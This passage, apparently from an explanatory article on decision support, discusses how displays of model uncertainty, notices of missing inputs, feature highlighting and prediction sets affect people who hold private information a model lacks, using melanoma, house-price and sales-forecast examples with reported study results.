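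Even a truthful forecast from a consistent doctor reduces many facts to one number or a short list. In the melanoma example, the recalibrated model reports 25.8% for all 124 patients with a plain photo and a changed lesion. As before, suppose that 20 of them also have a parent who had melanoma, which puts their risk at 40%. The risk for the other 104 is then 23%. At a decision threshold of 33%, only the 20 need a biopsy, but the model's figure is below the threshold for all 124. The doctor could express the difference by recording a probability instead of "worried", and the developer could then calibrate to finer levels of confidence, though each level would have fewer past cases. Until then, the figure is correct on average for patients who worry the doctor, but it doesn't reflect everything she knows about the individual patient.

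## What the display of uncertainty can and cannot do

Many organisations use a model as it comes and can change only what their staff see on the screen. The software computes everything it displays from the model features, so if $g(X)$ is the display,

$$\Pr\big(Y \mid X, g(X)\big) = \Pr(Y \mid X).$$

The 1,000 melanoma patients with identical features all get the same display, however good its design. Their risk is 25.8% if the lesion has changed and 5.5% if it hasn't, and the doctor can't learn whose lesion has changed from the display's wording, charts or colours.

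A display can still affect what the doctor does with the patient's answer. In the earlier biopsy example, making the best use of the answers cut the total loss from 720 to 524. A good display might help a doctor achieve this reduction by making clear what the 8% leaves out. It might also prompt a doctor to ask about changes when they otherwise wouldn't have.

### Telling users what the model did not receive

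Holstein and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, which is to name the facts that the model lacks. They asked 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction, but the model had received only five of the eight. It lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's materials and finish. With all eight facts, the model's accuracy would have been 80.6% instead of 69.8%.

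One group received no notice that the model lacked three facts about each house. Before starting, a second group read a single notice that listed those facts. A third read the same notice and also saw the three facts highlighted for every house. All participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 predictions, but not after the last 12, which the researchers used to compare the groups.

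The constant reminders changed how experienced house browsers used the model. Without them, many largely disregarded it. One participant who had read the notice only once said the model didn't help, partly because of the facts it lacked. With reminders, experienced participants relied more on combining the model's prediction with the three missing facts.

But this didn't make their predictions significantly more accurate. All three groups did better than the model. People with constant reminders were about $20,200 closer to the true price than the model, and people with no notice were $17,500 closer. That difference could be due to chance. Among the 492 participants with less experience, the single notice slightly increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the single notice reduced trust in the model without showing people how to correct its predictions, and that the constant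 reminders avoided this by limiting the distrust to three facts.

Reminders may help more in harder settings. People can check eight facts one by one, and after feedback on 12 houses, even those who saw no notice had learned to use the bathrooms and the rating. A call screener in Allegheny County uses a tool with hundreds of inputs and doesn't get immediate feedback.

Even an accurate notice that a model lacks a fact can lead users to adjust too much for it. The type of heating, for example, predicted prices well on its own, but giving it to the model would have raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other inputs already contained most of the same information. A user who adjusts fully for the heating therefore counts the same evidence twice. Participants avoided this mistake, perhaps because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating and they could see that it rarely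 mattered. Designers can measure such overlap only if someone has recorded the missing fact.

### Users who split the difference

A user who knows that the model is missing a fact still has to decide how far to move from its prediction. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they know anything useful. They call this naive advice weighting.

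Suppose software forecasts sales of 500 units for each of two products, the best forecast possible from past sales. A manager knows that one product will have a promotion that adds 200 units. She also reads the sales graph too optimistically, so her own forecasts are 40 units too high.

| Product | Software | Manager | Average of the two | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 500 | 540 | 520 | 500 |
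| Promotion | 500 | 740 | 620 | 700 |

If she averages her forecast with the software's, she ends up 20 units too far from the software's forecast for the first product, where she knows nothing extra, and 80 units too close to it for the second, where she knows something the software doesn't. No fixed weight is right for both products, because she should ignore her own forecast for the first and give it five sixths of the weight for the second.

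In the first experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and this habit increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In the second, showing people which inputs the algorithm uses (feature transparency) reduced errors by 25%, even when the algorithm's workings remained hidden. In the third, the researchers encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only to account for their private information, and errors fell by 34%.

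These gains are much larger than those in the house experiment, possibly because the house model always lacked the same three facts, so participants could learn one way of correcting it. When private information is valuable for only some products, people have to recognise which ones, and knowing the algorithm's inputs helps them do so.

Software can also ask for the adjustment directly. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their whole forecast with asking only how much to adjust for what the algorithm doesn't know. The manager would answer "540" and "740" to the first question, but "0" and "200" to the second. Using the second pair of answers keeps her misreading of the graph out of the calculation.

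The study's theory concerns random errors, and a simple calculation reproduces its main predictions. Let $v$ be the variance of the private fact's effect, $a$ the variance of a person's random errors in using the public data, and $b$ the variance of their errors in judging the private fact. If all of these are independent, and software makes the best linear use of each answer, asking for the adjustment reduces the squared error by

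$$\frac{a v^2}{(v+b)(v+a+b)}.$$

With $v = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the remaining error is 0.56 if the software asks for a whole forecast and 0.20 if it asks for an adjustment. The advantage of asking for an adjustment grows when people handle the public data less consistently, shrinks when they judge the private fact less consistently, and disappears if they make no random errors. Experiments with students and online workers supported the theory.

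The remote doctor would similarly have to estimate how many times as likely a patient with melanoma is to report a change than a patient without it. If she entered 4, the software could multiply the odds by 4 and display 25.8%. That number would include her private information only because she entered it. She would also have to know what the model received, since a ratio of 4 is far too high when the photo already shows the growth.

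### Displays that make a model more persuasive

Listing a model's inputs is different from explaining how it uses them, and such an explanation can make people less able to correct the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw identical predictions, with or without the model's internal workings. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

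Explanations of individual recommendations can have a similar drawback. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, explanations improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. A hospital with an accurate model could therefore measure an overall benefit even though explanations made its doctors less accurate in the cases where they most needed to overrule the model.

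A statement of uncertainty can be persuasive too. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people an advisor's best guess about quantities such as future deaths from COVID-19, with or without a confidence interval. In all but one of their studies, people were more inclined to choose the advisor's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Neither the interval's confidence level (75% or 95%) nor the quality of the advice made a difference.

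If people respond to "90% coverage" in the same way, the label could make a doctor more willing to accept the model's answer of "harmless" for a patient whose lesion has changed. The studies didn't test this, but they give a designer reason to measure whether users disagree with the model when they should, since greater agreement with the model is not evidence that a display works.

### Showing facts in place of a prediction

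Software could also show the user a few important facts from the record instead of a prediction. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study software that chooses which facts from a long record to show for each case. They argue that people can check such facts and combine them with private information more easily than a bare number. For example, if the software highlights a ring of new pigment, the doctor can see that the photo already shows growth and that the patient's report of a change adds little.

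The effect of highlighting depends on how users interpret what the software leaves out. Guo and Spiess call users sophisticated if they take into account why the software chose certain facts, and naive if they consider only the facts themselves. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a parent who had melanoma, and that the software always highlights this fact. When the software doesn't highlight it, a sophisticated doctor concludes that neither parent had melanoma, while a naive doctor still puts the probability that one did at 10%, the rate among all patients.

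Private information also affects the two kinds of user differently. Guo and Spiess prove that it never increases a sophisticated user's expected squared error when inferring the facts the software has not shown. The designer's worst case is therefore a sophisticated user who knows nothing extra, and the highlighting rule that is best for that user also has the best worst-case result across everything such users might know. A designer can choose this rule without finding out what they know.

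The result doesn't hold for naive users. Suppose the doctor also notices which patients are unusually worried, and that these include 60 of the 100 with an affected parent and 140 of the other 900. Overall, 30% of worried patients and 5% of the others have an affected parent. A naive doctor applies these figures even when the software has highlighted nothing:

| What the naive doctor uses | Probability given to the 900 patients without an affected parent | Total squared error |
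|---|---|---|
| Only the software | 10% for all | 9.0 |
| The software and the patient's worry | 30% for 140, 5% for 760 | 14.5 |

Worry is informative in the full population, but it makes this doctor's estimates worse because the missing highlight already rules out an affected parent. A sophisticated doctor makes no error with or without it. Real doctors may be somewhere between the two. A designer could reduce the problem by displaying "no parent with melanoma on record" when the record lists none.

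Even for sophisticated users, the guarantee is limited. A rule with the best worst-case performance may not be the best rule for a particular doctor, and may use one of its few highlights on something the patient has just told the doctor. The best rule for sophisticated users is also very hard to compute in general, while the best rule for naive users is manageable to compute if the number of highlights is small and fixed.

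Guo and Spiess simulated a home buyer, without human participants, using survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. They scaled the buyer's error so that it was 1 when the software showed nothing. When the software highlighted ten facts, the error was 0.39 if it chose the same facts for every home and 0.16 if it chose them separately for each. Showing all 43 available facts gave an error of 0.24, which suggests that more information can be worse.

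That comparison is too favourable to highlighting. The software chose facts for each home by checking how close they would bring the buyer's estimate to the home's recorded value, which was one of the things the buyer was trying to estimate. Software that doesn't have this value can't choose facts this way.

The simulated buyer also combined the facts by an exact formula, whereas real people combine facts less well, as Einhorn's pathologists did. If a hospital replaced the probability with highlighted facts, it would lose the model's weighting of the evidence, which is the part of the work that models do best. Showing both would keep that weighting and help the doctor avoid counting any of the evidence twice.

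### Explaining what one side adds to the other

Most explanations describe what affected the model's prediction, whether or not the user already knew it. Guo and colleagues use their value-of-information measure to pick out what is new to the user. They apply it to individual outputs as well as to whole models.

In the earlier umbrella example, adding the computer forecast to the person's own choice reduced the loss by 700 over 100 days. All the reduction came from the 60 days with a dry forecast, because on 20 of those days the person would have carried an umbrella when it was better to leave it at home. A wet forecast doesn't change the best choice, whatever the person had decided, so its added value is zero. An explanation based on this measure would draw attention to dry forecasts.

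Guo and colleagues built such an explanation by adapting SHAP, a common method that shows how much each input raised or lowered a model's prediction. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, shows how the inputs affect the value the prediction adds to people's own decisions. In their house-price experiment, people who saw ILIV-SHAP alongside SHAP reduced their errors more than people who saw only SHAP or no explanation.

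This method helps with what the model knows and the user doesn't, which is the reverse of private information. It could still help a doctor who has private information, because seeing which part of the model's evidence is new to them makes them less likely to count the shared part twice. The experiment didn't test this possibility separately.

In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to read another model's recommendation alongside text available to the user, such as a radiology report. The language model lists findings in the text that could improve the decision and that the recommendation doesn't already reflect. Training rewards it for findings that raise the best achievable payoff, gives no reward for findings that aren't in the text, and teaches it to list nothing when the text adds nothing useful.

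In one test, the researchers generated diagnoses from all the findings in chest X-ray reports, but withheld two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, from the model that made the recommendation. COMPLLLM recovered this kind of withheld information. In a study of content moderation, its lists improved people's decisions. That study is weaker evidence about private information, because the recommendation and the moderator's decision were based on the same text. The lists could show what others had overlooked or weighed differently, but not facts that only the moderator had.

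The method is promising for hospitals where one model reads images and the notes contain the patient's history. If a nurse has written "patient says the patch has doubled in size", software could place that sentence next to the 8% and mark it as information the image model never received. But software can't find a remark that nobody wrote down. It also needs past cases with known outcomes to learn which remarks matter.

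### Trials of prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people classified images and text. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets, which are longer when the model is less certain, than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage guarantee.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found that, for easy images, people with prediction sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers. The sets helped most with images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were short.

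In both trials, participants judged the same material as the model and had no other information about the case. The results therefore show how people respond to a model's uncertainty about shared evidence. A doctor can tell from the length of a set that a photo is hard to classify, but the length can't reflect a change that only the patient has noticed. The 124 patients with a changed lesion get the same one-item set as everyone else with that photo.

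Better coverage for a group doesn't guarantee better decisions about that group either. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) measured how much prediction sets improved people's accuracy on different groups of cases. Sets with equal coverage across groups led to more unequal outcomes than sets with only an overall guarantee. Groups that are hard for the model need longer sets to reach the same coverage, and longer sets help people less. Participants again had no private information, but the finding is relevant to the separate thresholds described earlier, which covered every patient with a changed lesion only by listing both diagnoses and leaving the doctor to decide.

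To test how well displays of uncertainty work for people with private information, researchers would have to give some participants a relevant fact that the model lacks, as the house experiment did, and compare displays. Without such a fact, a trial may favour whichever display makes people follow an accurate model most closely.

Warnings about unusual cases have a similar limit. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested messages about cases outside the range of the algorithm's training data. Warnings and endorsements together brought people's predictions 49% closer to the best possible ones. But software can give such a warning only when the unusual value is among its inputs. If it receives only a photo of an ordinary-looking mole, it gives no warning, even if the patient has described something alarming.

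### When a badly calibrated display teaches better judgement

A display can also change how people judge later cases without the model. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 pictures and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each judgement. Finally, they judged 180 pictures with no help.

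The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers displayed its predictions in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 100%. A third saw only the label, "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the error of the other two groups hardly changed. According to the study's fitted curves, when people in this group were 95% sure, they were right roughly 70% of the time before seeing the AI's predictions and 83% afterwards.

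These novices learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells they should be less certain about. Their ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart improved no more than the other groups' did. The well-calibrated display probably failed to help because novices already gave too many extreme answers, and an accurate model's calibrated probabilities are also extreme.

The participants had only the pictures the AI had, so the experiment doesn't show how people combine private information with a prediction. The experiment is relevant because users have to judge how strong their private evidence is, and overconfident people may adjust the prediction too far. Practice with a cautious model might help them, but this is untested, and the experiment measured learning only within a single session.

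A hospital shouldn't use a deliberately cautious number for actual decisions. Suppose the software displayed 20% instead of 8% for the melanoma patients. A doctor who correctly multiplied the odds by 4 for a changed lesion and by 2/3 for an unchanged one would get 50% and 14%. Both are above the 10% threshold, so she would order biopsies for all 1,000 patients and have a loss of 920 rather than 524. The study recommends keeping the model's calibrated probability available and labelling any version altered for teaching. A probability recalibrated to the user's recorded confidence is different from the altered figure because it is meant to match real frequencies.

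### A fuller label for the skin example

The label "90% coverage" doesn't name the patients it describes, or what the software knew about them. For a patient with a plain photo, the remote doctor's screen could instead read:

> The list contains only "harmless". The software estimates an 8% risk of melanoma from the photo. Among last year's patients with a confirmed diagnosis, about 90 in 100 had lists that contained that diagnosis. This is an average over those patients, not the chance that this list is right. The software used only the photo and had no information about the patient's age, symptoms or family history, or about whether the lesion has changed. What you know about these may make the risk higher or lower than 8%. The estimate already accounts for any growth visible in the photo.

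This wording is an untested illustration. It includes the probability because a doctor can't apply a likelihood ratio to a list. It refers to confirmed diagnoses because the clinic may never learn the outcome for patients doctors reassured and sent home. The words "higher or lower" matter because the risk falls to 5.5% when the patient reports no change. The last sentence is a warning against counting visible growth twice, but it doesn't show how much the patient's report still adds.

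A doctor who reads the label and learns that the lesion has changed must still judge how strong that evidence is. At the 10% threshold she doesn't need an exact figure, since any likelihood ratio above 1.28 justifies a biopsy. If the threshold were closer to 25%, the decision would depend on whether the ratio was 3 or 5, which she couldn't determine from the label.

The house experiment suggests putting such a notice beside each prediction instead of mentioning it once in training. It also suggests checking whether less experienced doctors respond to the notice by distrusting the model altogether. A hospital could randomly assign doctors to the short or the full label and compare the harm from missed melanomas and needless biopsies, particularly among patients who reported something the photo didn't show.

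A label is also less likely to mislead if it lists what the model received rather than what it lacked. A list of missing facts can never be complete, and a doctor might assume that the model used any fact not on it, such as that the patient takes a drug that weakens the immune system. "The software used only the photo" avoids this because it rules out everything the doctor might know from elsewhere. The Allegheny tool has too many inputs for so short a label, so its screen would have to describe them by type and state prominently that the score does not reflect what the caller said.
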